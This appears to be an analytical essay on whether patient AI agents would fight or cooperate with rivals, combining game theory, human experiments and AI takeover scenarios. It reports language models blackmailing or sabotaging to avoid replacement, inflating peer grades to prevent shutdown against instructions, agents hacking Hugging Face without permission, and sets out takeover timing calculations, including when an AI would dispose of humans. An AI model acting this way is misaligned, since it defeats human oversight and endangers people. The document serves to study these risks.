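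Some agents also follow rules about their own conduct. An AI that runs a company might refuse to break into a competitor's computers, even if this would secure the company's future. Such a rule protects the competitor only if the AI does not weigh it against everything else. If breaking the rule counts as a fixed loss, a patient enough AI will accept the loss, just as the critical cost in Saklakov's model grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. The AI might also look for a method its rules don't cover, such as buying the competitor and closing it. Tarsney notes that if people know nothing about an AI's values, they have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. Developers who train an AI to follow rules have at least some influence over whether it is averse or attracted to power.

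Carlsmith thinks these limits matter much less if an AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. It would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a method that violates none of its scruples. Even a slight preference for having the power might then be enough to motivate a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be in roughly this position, so limits on goals are a weaker answer to their argument than to the argument from patience, in which an agent accepts terrible odds.

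### Language models facing replacement

Language models are the most capable AI systems that researchers can test today. A model that learns that another system will replace it faces the problem of rivals on a small scale. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a survey of such experiments, Yang describes models that turned to blackmail and espionage when threatened with replacement.

The AI's apparent defense of itself against a successor seems to have depended heavily on how the prompts were worded. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a March 2026 Google DeepMind study, which found that the earlier behavior came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that language, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing. DeepMind's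 researchers added that companies almost never use such language in their prompts.

A patient maximizer would not need to be reminded that its goal was important. If a model resists replacement only when the prompt stresses the goal, the more natural explanation is that it is following the emphasis in its instructions. Blackmail also targets the people deciding on the replacement rather than the new system, so it is poor evidence that the model wants to eliminate rivals.

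Another way to look for maximizers is to check whether such behavior increases with training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They tested the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 points in its training, using the same 76 prompts each time. The prompts invite the model to reason about actions such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained such reasoning.

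| Point in training | Answers with such reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After learning from example answers | 25% | 16–36% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38% | 28–49% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46% | 34–58% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% | 5–20% |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose early and then fell to less than half its starting level. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it fell from 36% after the example answers to 22% at the end. This is evidence against the idea that pushing a model harder toward a goal always makes it more inclined to seek survival and power.

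This is not strong evidence, because changing one answer moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues found that the overall drop was statistically significant, although their abstract and main text give slightly different figures. They tested only what the model wrote, not what it would do with real tools. The training tasks also ended as soon as a program had checked the answer, so the model had little reason to think about the distant future.

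### How models treat other models

An agent that wanted to remove its rivals should welcome it when someone else removes them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that language models often try to prevent another model's shutdown instead. In the study, eight models were given routine work at a fictional company, such as grading another model's performance or managing the files on a server. If the model did the work honestly, the company would shut the other model down. The instructions told the model about its past dealings with the other model but never asked it to protect that model.

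All eight models sometimes disobeyed their instructions to keep the other model running, for example by giving it a better grade than it had earned. They did this most often for cooperative peers, at rates of up to 99%, but also for peers they recognized as uncooperative. According to Kahn, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Dawn Song, who led the research, told him that her team's prompts did not stress the task's importance. So DeepMind's explanation for the earlier experiments does not seem to fit these.

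The models also protected themselves more when they knew about a peer. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro prevented its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, its peer would lose a partner. It wrote about the peer as a friend, whereas a maximizer might protect itself because a rival was nearby.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, their results also differed from the ones they had published. The 99.7% rate at which Gemini 3 Flash saved a friendly peer, the most dramatic number in the press coverage, therefore deserves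 little weight.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. This result fits a suggestion by Potter's team, quoted in Fortune (2026), that the models may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". It fits less well with their other suggestion, that the models feel something like solidarity with other AIs. Song says her team does not know the cause, and the models may simply be playing a role or repeating patterns from their training data.

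More capable models might behave differently. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less, though not at every step up in size. With more reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peers more, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protected them less. In a version of OLMo-3-7B, the total rate of misbehavior hardly changed over three stages of training (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the forms it took did. A model that scores well on a test for one kind of behavior may therefore have the same tendency in another form.

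None of this suggests that today's models see other AIs as rivals to remove. But the peers in these experiments were colleagues who posed no threat, so the tests could not show how a model would treat a competitor that might destroy it. AIs that protect each other could also endanger people, even if none of them wanted to rule alone. *Peer preservation in LLMs* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after forming an unauthorized group and acting without permission to help one another.

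### Simulated nuclear crises

Models can behave much more aggressively when an experiment makes them opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in a crisis. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 329 turns across 21 games.

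No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under severe pressure, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to concessions. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Conflict also escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they said. This counts somewhat against the idea that credibility brings peace, although a credible announcement is much weaker than a treaty that neither side can break.

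Deadlines had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none without a deadline to winning 75% with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive when it had unlimited time but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. A short horizon made this model more dangerous, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from patience.

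I would not read much into the reversal. Each of these percentages comes from eight games or fewer, and a deadline in a game is not a discount rate. The models were told to act as national leaders in a crisis, and every game produced a clear winner. A model that plays a ruthless leader well may be imitating the many books and articles about ruthless leaders in its training data. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but were highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

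### Patience and the limits of these tests

None of these experiments measured whether a model discounts the future. An agent with a discount rate of 5% a year values a reward a day away only about 0.013% less than the same reward today. In a test that lasts a few minutes or hours, it would behave almost the same as an agent that does not discount at all. A model might protect itself to pursue goals over the next thousand years, to finish today's task, or because it is copying a character in a story, and these tests cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

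The tests also never offered a model the choice at the center of the argument, which is whether to give up something valuable now in return for permanent safety from a rival. In Payne's crises, nothing that happened after the final turn could affect the result, so even a perfectly patient player had no distant future to protect. To measure patience, researchers would have to offer a model that choice repeatedly, vary how far away the benefits were, and find a way to get it to treat the benefits as real. Researchers can more easily set the discount factor directly in a small simulated world, but the agents there are much simpler than language models.

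The restraint of today's models might not last if later systems have longer-term goals. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about an unlimited future, since even running a company or managing someone's retirement savings involves years or decades. But he warns that an AI could acquire such a goal without anyone intending it. Developers might train a model to avoid causing harm, and the model might take this to include harm in the distant future. It would then have a goal with no end date, even if all its training tasks took only a few minutes.

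## Does caring about the future lead rivals to fight or to cooperate?

If AIs acquired goals with no end date, they might become more dangerous to each other or get along better. Game theory supports both predictions. In some models, players who care about the future cooperate because they don't want to spoil it. In others, they fight because a victory today would benefit them for a long time.

The First World War offers examples of both cooperation and fighting. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that enemy units became more cooperative when they faced each other in the trenches for long periods. But the war continued long after both sides could see that neither would win quickly. A raid on the opposite trench could not bring lasting dominance, but the economists McBride and Skaperdas suggest in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of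 the future* (2014) that the chance of such dominance kept the war going.

### Cooperation under the threat of punishment

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Now suppose they play indefinitely instead of once, and each cooperates until the other betrays, then betrays forever. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Betraying is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), because the traitor gets 5 points now and 1 in every later round. At a factor of 0.3, betraying is worth more (5.4 points versus 4.3). At 0.9, cooperating is worth more (30 versus 14). The two are equal at 0.5.

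Patience makes cooperation possible here but does not guarantee it. Two players who always betray each other have no reason to change, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The political scientist Dustin Tingley reviews the experiments in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) and reports that early studies of repeated play had mixed results. Pedro Dal Bó found clearer support in 2005 by comparing games with a known number of rounds to games of the same average length that had a fixed chance of continuing after each round. People cooperated more when they were more likely to meet again, and the number of rounds alone did not explain the difference.

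Axelrod called this influence of future dealings on present choices "the shadow of the future". It encourages cooperation only if the victim of a betrayal can hit back. If an AI betrays its rival and destroys it in the same move, there is no later round in which the rival could retaliate.

### When one victory is enough

In *Conflict Without Misperception or Incomplete Information* (2000), Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas studied rivals who gain a lasting advantage by winning today. In their model, which has a limited number of periods, rivals who value the future more are more likely to fight.

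McBride and Skaperdas extend the idea to rivals who may face each other forever. In each period, two sides want the same prize, and both pay for arms. If they settle, they divide the prize, stay armed and face the same choice next period. If they fight, the war destroys part of that period's prize and the winner takes the rest. The loser can never fight again, so the winner gets the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms.

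Suppose two equally strong sides compete for a prize of 100 points, each spends 30 on arms, and a war destroys 30. If they settle, each gets 20 points per period. If they fight, the winner gets 40 points in the first period and 100 in each later one, while the loser loses 30 points and gets nothing after that.

| Discount factor | Value to each side of settling | Value to each side of fighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
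| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 4,955 |

At the three higher discount factors, both sides expect to gain from the war, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players would be better off if they could avoid betraying each other. Neither side is in decline or afraid of a surprise attack. An armed peace would be perfectly safe but expensive.

The critical discount factor depends on two costs. Let *D* be what a war destroys and *E* what the two sides together spend on arms per period. By the time they bargain, they have already paid for the current period's arms. Fighting therefore costs the pair *D*, while settling costs them *E* in every later period, which is worth γ*E*/(1 − γ) today. If settling is cheaper overall, one side can pay the other enough to make both prefer it. If fighting is cheaper, no payment can do that. The costs are equal when

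γ = *D*/(*D* + *E*)

If *D* is 30 and *E* is 60, the critical factor is 1/3, so these rivals fight even if they value next year only half as much as this year. Equivalently, they fight if their discount rate is below *E*/*D*. The table gives this critical rate for wars in which the pair loses half a year's prize or ten years' prizes.

| Combined yearly spending on arms | Critical rate if war costs half a year's prize | Critical rate if war costs ten years' prizes |
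| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the prize | 20% | 1% |
| 1% of the prize | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% of the prize | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Rivals whose weapons are cheap and destructive prefer war only if they are very patient. But if they do not discount the future at all, they will fight as long as staying armed costs anything, because the loss from war is fixed and happens once, while spending on arms adds up until it exceeds that loss. Comparing long-run averages leads to the same result, because the winner gets 100 points per period, which is more than two armed rivals have left to share.

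Patient rivals may also spend more on arms. In another version of the model, each side chooses its own spending, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If war destroys half of one period's prize, each side spends about 2.4 times the prize at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 4.9 times at 0.95. They could spend this much once, to win a future worth ten or twenty prizes, but not in every period. In this version, the rivals fight at any discount factor above about 0.44.

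### The price of staying armed

Winning only transfers the loser's share to the winner, so it brings the pair no overall gain. They gain from fighting only because they no longer have to spend money on arms afterward. If each could disarm and verify that the other had too, *E* would fall to zero and they would have no reason to fight, however patient they were.

At a discount factor of 0.75, each side in the example expects 155 points from war. If they paid for arms only in the first period, then disarmed and split the prize equally, each would get 170. They would also expect 170 each if they tossed a coin for the whole prize and the loser gave up without a fight. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argues that both sides in any war would prefer a free lottery with the same odds, if they could make the loser accept the result.

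Verification also uses resources, and a patient agent would care a great deal about any loss that recurred. At a discount factor of 0.75, the two sides should disarm if inspections reduce their combined payoff by less than 10 points per period. At 0.99, the limit is about 0.3 points. If they did not discount the future at all, they would prefer war to a treaty that imposed even a tiny recurring loss. A merger could avoid this problem if the loss from it occurred only once.

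But the model also assumes that the winner never needs arms again. A real winner might have to guard against people building a new AI or its own copies developing different goals. If guarding took as many resources as the old rivalry, the war would save nothing. Patient rivals should therefore compare the resources they would use each year living together with those they would use ruling alone.

War could also do permanent damage, whereas McBride and Skaperdas assume that it destroys part of only one period's prize. Powell analyzes a war that destroys a fixed share of everything from then on. If neither side gains an advantage by rearming for an attack, very patient states prefer war only if that share is smaller than the share they spend on arms. If a war would destroy 10% and they spend 6%, they should keep the peace, but if they spend 12%, at least one of them should attack. So even an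 agent that does not discount the future can prefer an armed peace. The winner might be able to rebuild a ruined data center, but it could not recover the energy and matter the war had wasted.

President Eisenhower considered a similar argument in 1953. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war". He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he worried about paying for it forever. The United States kept paying for deterrence and did not attack.

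These calculations also assume that each extra unit is worth as much as the last. An agent with diminishing returns may prefer a sure half to an even chance of everything. Suppose a very patient agent values each period's income by its square root, so 100 points are worth 10 to it and 25 points are worth 5. An even chance of 100 points per period is worth 5, so the agent prefers to settle if it keeps more than 25 points per period, which means spending less than 25 on arms. In the example, it spends 30 and keeps only 20, so it would still fight. An agent trying to make as many paperclips as possible would fight even if it had to spend far less on arms.

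### Splitting and flipping in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with the same prize and costs as in the example. To avoid suggesting war, they called settling "split" and fighting "flip". Each pair of students chose once per match, and if either student chose to flip, a random draw picked the winner. After each round, the computer continued the match with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. This probability works like a discount factor, just as a constant hazard rate does.

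| Chance of another round | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought much more often when the match might continue. Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities in his Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, where a longer expected future led to more cooperation. Together, the two experiments suggest that a longer expected future makes people more likely to cooperate if betrayal would bring retaliation, but more likely to fight if victory would be permanent.

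Pairs also settled much less often than individuals chose to, because either side could start a fight alone. When the chance of another round was 0.75, a third of the choices were to split, but only 8% of pairs settled.

The students only partly followed the theory, which predicts that a risk-neutral player will never fight when the chance of another round is 0 and always fight when it is 0.5 or more. More than a quarter of choices in one-round matches were to fight, and about a third of choices in longer matches were to settle. The rate of fighting did not differ significantly overall between 0.5 and 0.75. Some students may have disliked risk or unequal results, and others may have misunderstood the game. Of the 52 students who could explain why a longer future made them more likely to fight, 75% broadly followed the predicted pattern, compared with 40% of the rest.

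In the experiment, defeat was permanent and no one could disarm. The results are therefore good evidence that many people will fight under those conditions, but they are no evidence of how often real rivals face them.

McBride and Skaperdas think civil wars may be a real example. Civil wars since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough for each side to learn the other's strength, so hidden information alone probably doesn't explain them. They suggest that the fighters are gambling on a long-term advantage. They also say that people in ethnic and religious conflicts often value the future highly, because they identify with the future of their group or hope for salvation. This is plausible but hard to check. Tingley notes that scholars have struggled to measure how much political leaders care about the future.

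### When power is about to shift

Patience can cause war even when neither side spends anything on arms. Powell shows that a large, rapid shift in power can make a peaceful deal impossible. The side that is about to grow stronger would like to avoid war by promising generous terms, but once it is strong it will want to break its promise. Its rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

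Suppose A and B share a prize worth 1 per period. A would win a war with probability 0.8 now but only 0.2 from the next period on, and a war would permanently reduce the prize by 10%. If A fights now, it expects 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 per period, which is worth 0.72/(1 − γ) in total.

B can offer A at most the whole prize in the current period. From the next period on, B could expect 0.72 per period by fighting, so it will never accept less, and A can get at most 0.28. With a discount factor of γ, peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.28γ/(1 − γ) to A. Fighting is worth more than this if γ is above 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39. If γ is 0.9, fighting is worth 7.2 to A and the best possible peace about 3.5.

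If B could bind itself to keep compensating A after the shift, both would be better off than in a war. Letting A read B's code would not be enough, because the code might show that B would break its promise.

The more patient A is, the slower the shift can be and still give A reason to attack. Suppose A's odds fall from 0.8 to 0.2 over *n* years, and B lets A have the whole prize until then. By the same calculation, an immediate war is worth more to A than any peaceful deal if γ to the power of *n* is more than about 0.39. At a discount rate of 5%, this holds for declines that take up to 19 years. At 1%, the limit is about 95 years, and at 0.1% it is about 945. A very patient agent could have reason to attack a rival that will not overtake it for centuries.

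The shift must also be large compared with the damage. If war would permanently destroy 10% of everything, a very patient agent has reason to fight over a shift only if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy 25%, the fall must be more than 33 points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. This limit applies even to an agent that does not discount the future.

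Powell explains that an advantage to striking first creates the same problem, because a side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to attack. Suppose the side that attacks first has a 60% chance of winning, 20 points more than if it were attacked first. If war would destroy only 10% of the prize, each side expects 54% of the prize from striking first, and no division can give both sides that much. Two AIs that could each disable the other with a surprise cyberattack might be in this position.

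Rivals can also shift the balance of power by making a deal, if what they divide is useful in war. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Computing power could be another, since an AI that gives some away becomes weaker in the next round of bargaining. Fearon showed that this need not lead to war if each concession shifts the odds only slightly. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side keeps agreeing because fighting would leave it no better off. War becomes a risk when a single concession shifts the odds sharply, as might happen if a state gave up a mountain pass or an AI gave up its only chip factory.

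Tingley tested the effect of a shift in power in a bargaining experiment with 36 people in each of two groups. One player offered the other a share of a prize. If the second player refused, both paid 20% of the prize, and a lottery decided who would own it from then on. The second player had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first period, but only 30% later. With these numbers, the second player should reject every offer in the first period if the chance of another period is above 50%.

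After some practice, players rejected 51% of first offers when the chance of another period was 0.3, and 63% when it was 0.7. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test). The difference was clearer for offers of at least half the prize, with rejection rates of 45% and 61%. The high rejection rate in the shorter-future group may partly reflect low offers. In theory, the first player should have offered 73% of the prize, but the average offer was 56% at first and 63% after practice.

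### Two agents in a maze

Experiments on artificial agents can set the discount factor directly. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) describes one such experiment in a simulated maze with 31 cells. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human's behavior stayed fixed while the AI learned how to respond to it, and the two agents' goals were random and unrelated.

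Harris and Suo applied a version of Turner and colleagues' measure of power to each agent, then calculated the correlation between the two agents' power across all positions. A negative correlation means that positions giving one agent more power tend to give the other less.

| | Discount factor 0.1 | Discount factor 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents can pass through each other | −0.54 | −0.32 |
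| Agents can block each other | −0.45 | −0.45 |

When the agents could pass through each other, the far-sighted pair were less opposed than the short-sighted pair. Making them block each other's way left the short-sighted agents less opposed, because both were worse off when they stood next to each other. It made the far-sighted agents more opposed, and the AI's most powerful positions were now those from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The advantage of trapping the human appeared quite abruptly as the discount factor rose above 0.9.

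This fits the idea that patience makes agents more hostile only if they can do something lasting to a rival. But while blocking stopped patience from reducing the opposition, it didn't make the far-sighted agents more opposed than the short-sighted ones.

The evidence is also very limited. It comes from one maze, and the correlations describe how useful the positions were, not how often the AI trapped the human. The human could not bargain, retaliate or learn that the AI was there. To hold the human in the corridor, the AI would have had to keep guarding the exit, which is closer to ruling over a rival than to eliminating one.

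### What would settle the question

Axelrod's argument and the model by McBride and Skaperdas are compatible, because they make different assumptions about what happens after a betrayal. Which better describes rival AIs depends on whether one could defeat another for good. An AI with hidden backups might return and retaliate, and other AIs or governments might punish the aggressor on its behalf. However, McBride and Skaperdas found in earlier work that their result also holds when a side drops out only after losing a series of small conflicts.

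The resources that arming and fighting would use up or destroy matter as much as the chance of a final victory. Arming might take few resources if AIs mostly need to defend their computers, or a great many if each has to match every improvement the other makes. We also don't know how much a war would permanently destroy, or whether a sole ruler would devote fewer resources to security than two rivals who watched each other.

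Patience also gives rivals more reason to build institutions that can enforce an agreement, such as courts. McBride and Skaperdas expect people who value the future highly to invest more in these institutions, which take time and many resources to build but can bring lasting peace. In their example, a war destroys 30 points. If building a reliable institution takes 20 points and maintaining it takes none, the rivals should build it instead of fighting. If building it takes 40 points, they would do better to fight. Patience makes both sides willing to give up a lot for permanent security, which they could get through either a war or a treaty.

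Researchers could test this with simulated agents by varying the discount factor and the rules of the game separately. A defeated agent would be gone for good in some games and return after a few rounds in others. Some pairs could verifiably disarm, and others could not. If patience led to more fighting only when defeat was permanent and disarmament was impossible, this would support McBride and Skaperdas's explanation. If patient agents fought more even when a defeated rival could return and retaliate, the threat of punishment would be a weaker safeguard than Axelrod's argument suggests.

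## Would removing rivals come before gathering resources?

A patient agent that plans to deal with its rivals, by force or by agreement, must also decide when to do it. It could make itself safe first and expand later. Expansion here means gathering matter, energy and computing power on a large scale to pursue its final goal. Or it could expand first and deal with its rivals from a stronger position. The best reason to expect security to come first is that an agent with billions of years ahead of it loses very little by delaying expansion.

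### The cost of delay

Suppose the resources within an agent's reach stay usable for *L* years and yield the same value each year. If the agent waits *T* years before using them, it loses *T*/*L* of the total. If *L* is one billion years, the agent loses one part in ten million by waiting a century and 0.1% by waiting a million years.

Now suppose the delay raises the agent's chance of lasting control from *p* to *p* + *g*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as (*p* + *g*)(1 − *T*/*L*) is greater than *p*, so the longest worthwhile delay is

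*T* = *L* × *g*/(*p* + *g*)

If the chance rises from 99% to 100%, this comes to *L*/100, or 10 million years. One percentage point is worth a longer delay to an agent with poor odds, because it is a larger proportional improvement. Going from 50% to 51% is worth a delay of about 20 million years, and going from 10% to 11% about 91 million.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made a similar calculation for humanity. He estimated that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, loses the potential for about 10^29 human lives, if computers could run simulated people. He still concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could change the settlement date only by years or decades. By his estimate, cutting the risk of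 permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would have the same reason to put safety before speed.

Waiting also puts some resources out of reach. The space between distant galaxies is expanding ever faster, so each year a few of them become impossible to reach, even at the speed of light. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the loss at about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so it would take 50 million years to lose 1% of it. These figures assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has no need for a desperate rush, because the proportional loss is what matters.

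An agent that discounts the future, or that might not survive the wait, should accept only much shorter delays. The table gives the longest delay worth accepting to raise the chance of lasting control from 99% to 100%.

| What makes delay costly | Longest worthwhile delay |
| --- | --- |
| Discount rate of 5% | about 2.5 months |
| Discount rate of 1% | about 1 year |
| Discount rate of 0.1% | about 10 years |
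| No discounting, background hazard of 0.001% a year | about 1,000 years |
| No discounting, resources usable for a billion years | 10 million years |
| No discounting, loss of reachable galaxies only | about 50 million years |

An agent with a background hazard of 0.001% a year can expect to last 100,000 years, so it would almost certainly not survive a million-year delay, however long the stars burn. Expansion might be the best way to lower that hazard. Ord points out that a civilization spread across many stars and galaxies would be much more robust to disasters. An agent that feared accidents more than rivals might therefore expand first, although its distant copies could become rivals themselves.

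### Three uses for resources

The calculation so far assumes that an agent uses resources only to pursue its final goal. But an agent also needs resources to survive, such as electricity and replacement chips, and to stop its rivals, which may take computing power, factories and ways to watch what others are building. An agent that wants to make paperclips can wait millions of years to make them, but it can't wait that long to secure its power supply or keep up with a rival.

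How quickly a rival can overtake an agent depends on how fast industry grows. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, estimates that an economy of robots and factories run by superintelligent AI would at first double about once a year, and perhaps much faster later. Suppose two AIs start out equal, and one waits while the other doubles its strength every year. If each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of their combined strength, the AI that waits has a 33% chance after one year and a 0.1% chance after ten. Waiting ten years would therefore remove nearly all its chance of getting any resources, even though the delay itself would use up only one part in 100 million of a billion-year supply.

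A patient agent can therefore delay using the stars, but perhaps not building factories. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, writes that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will gain "unheard-of economic and military advantages". Pausing research could be just as dangerous. In Kokotajlo's earlier model of projects that hoard their discoveries, the leader's gap over the runner-up grows over time, so an AI that stopped to deal with one rival might fall behind another.

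This weakens the case for a strict order. If growth makes an agent safer, then an agent that puts security first will act the same way for a while as one that puts growth first. They will differ only when they have to choose between growing and acting against a rival.

### An AI that still needs people

An AI that depends on human industry has another reason to wait. It might be able to stop other AI projects while people still ran its power plants, but it could not get rid of the people. An essay on the AI Impacts blog argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also doom itself. The specialized chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each stage and much of the knowledge in the heads of engineers.

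The AI could learn to do all this work before it moved against anyone. But it would have to practice, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factories and power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force the necessary people to keep working, but it would need nearly all of them, and they are spread across the world.

One reader objected that the essay ignores obvious ways for an AI to reduce these problems, and that the interesting question is how long the AI would need people. For example, an AI could start without its own chip factory if it were confident enough that it could build one before its existing chips wore out.

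The answer also depends on how dangerous people are to the AI while it still needs them. Suppose an AI will be able to do without people in ten years, and until then they have a 1% chance per year of destroying it. It has about a 90% chance of surviving the wait. If getting rid of people now would leave it with a 30% chance of failing to keep its machines running, it should wait. Acting now would give it better odds only if people had more than about a 3.5% chance per year of destroying it. People who rely on an AI's need for them to keep them safe are therefore safest when the AI does not expect them to shut it down.

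Estimates of how long AI will need people vary widely. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes watching for an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when such a population might arrive in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does.

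Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread much more slowly than software. Six years ago he wrote about a company's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well and looked like they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots would also have to become cheap, durable and easy to repair. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

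Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the skills that limit chip production because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks software limits robots more than hardware does. AI might also skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines inspired by biology.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about a halfway stage, in which an AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if robots did most of the physical work. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone lines all need somebody nearby for the last 1% of the job. If Cotra is right, then well before an AI stopped depending on human industry, that dependence would protect only a tiny part of humanity.

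Even if a patient AI waited Lee's 50 years, it would lose only one part in 20 million of its billion-year supply. It would have no reason to hurry to gather resources from the stars, but 50 years is a very long time to hold off competing AIs.

### Growth that causes alarm

An AI that grows to become safer can end up less safe if others see its growth as a threat. Suppose it has a 50% chance of defeating its rivals today and would have a 90% chance after five years of rapid growth. If growing creates a 10% yearly risk that its rivals destroy it first, it has a 59% chance of surviving the five years and a 53% chance of both surviving and winning, so growing is slightly better than acting today. If the yearly risk is 15%, its chance of surviving and winning falls to 40%, and it should either act now or look for a settlement.

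Growth causes less alarm when other people profit from it. In *AI 2027*, investors and workers welcome the new factories, while the American and Chinese governments each believe they need the factories to keep up with the other. An AI that grew through ordinary trade could gather resources for years without appearing to prepare for conflict, though it would have to share some of the proceeds.

### Two published scenarios

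Two well-known stories about AI takeover show the order in which their authors expect an AI to gather resources and remove rivals, but they are not evidence that events would happen that way. The race ending of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows an American AI called Agent-5. Its only purpose is to make the world safe for the earlier AI that designed it, which covers both gathering resources and eliminating threats.

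Agent-5 starts by winning influence in its company and the government. It could attempt a coup in late 2027 but judges this too risky, because people might still switch it off. In 2028 it builds factories and robots with the help of the human economy, and reaches an understanding with its Chinese rival. In 2029 a successor that the two AIs designed together replaces them both and has no rival. The successor kills almost everyone in 2030, when people are in the way of its factories, and then spreads through the solar system.

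So growth begins first, a settlement then removes the only rival AI, and expansion into space comes last. By the time people die, they are more an obstacle to growth than a danger. The successor waits unusually long before it turns on them because it can keep improving its chances. This fits the idea that a patient agent loses little by waiting.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, puts the suppression of rivals earlier. In the book's scenario, according to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable first makes itself independent of its developer, then gathers money, computing power and robots. After about five months its main concern is other AI projects, and it sabotages those it can reach. Some military laboratories are out of reach, so it turns against humanity, while keeping alive the people it needs to run its infrastructure.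 It becomes a superintelligence three years after it appeared, and only then expands into space.

At that point Sable proceeds without delay, because stars are burning out and galaxies are receding. Ord advises against rushing because delay is worthwhile if it brings even a tiny gain in safety. Once Sable has nothing more to gain by waiting, that reason no longer applies, and the loss of three galaxies a year is reason enough to start.

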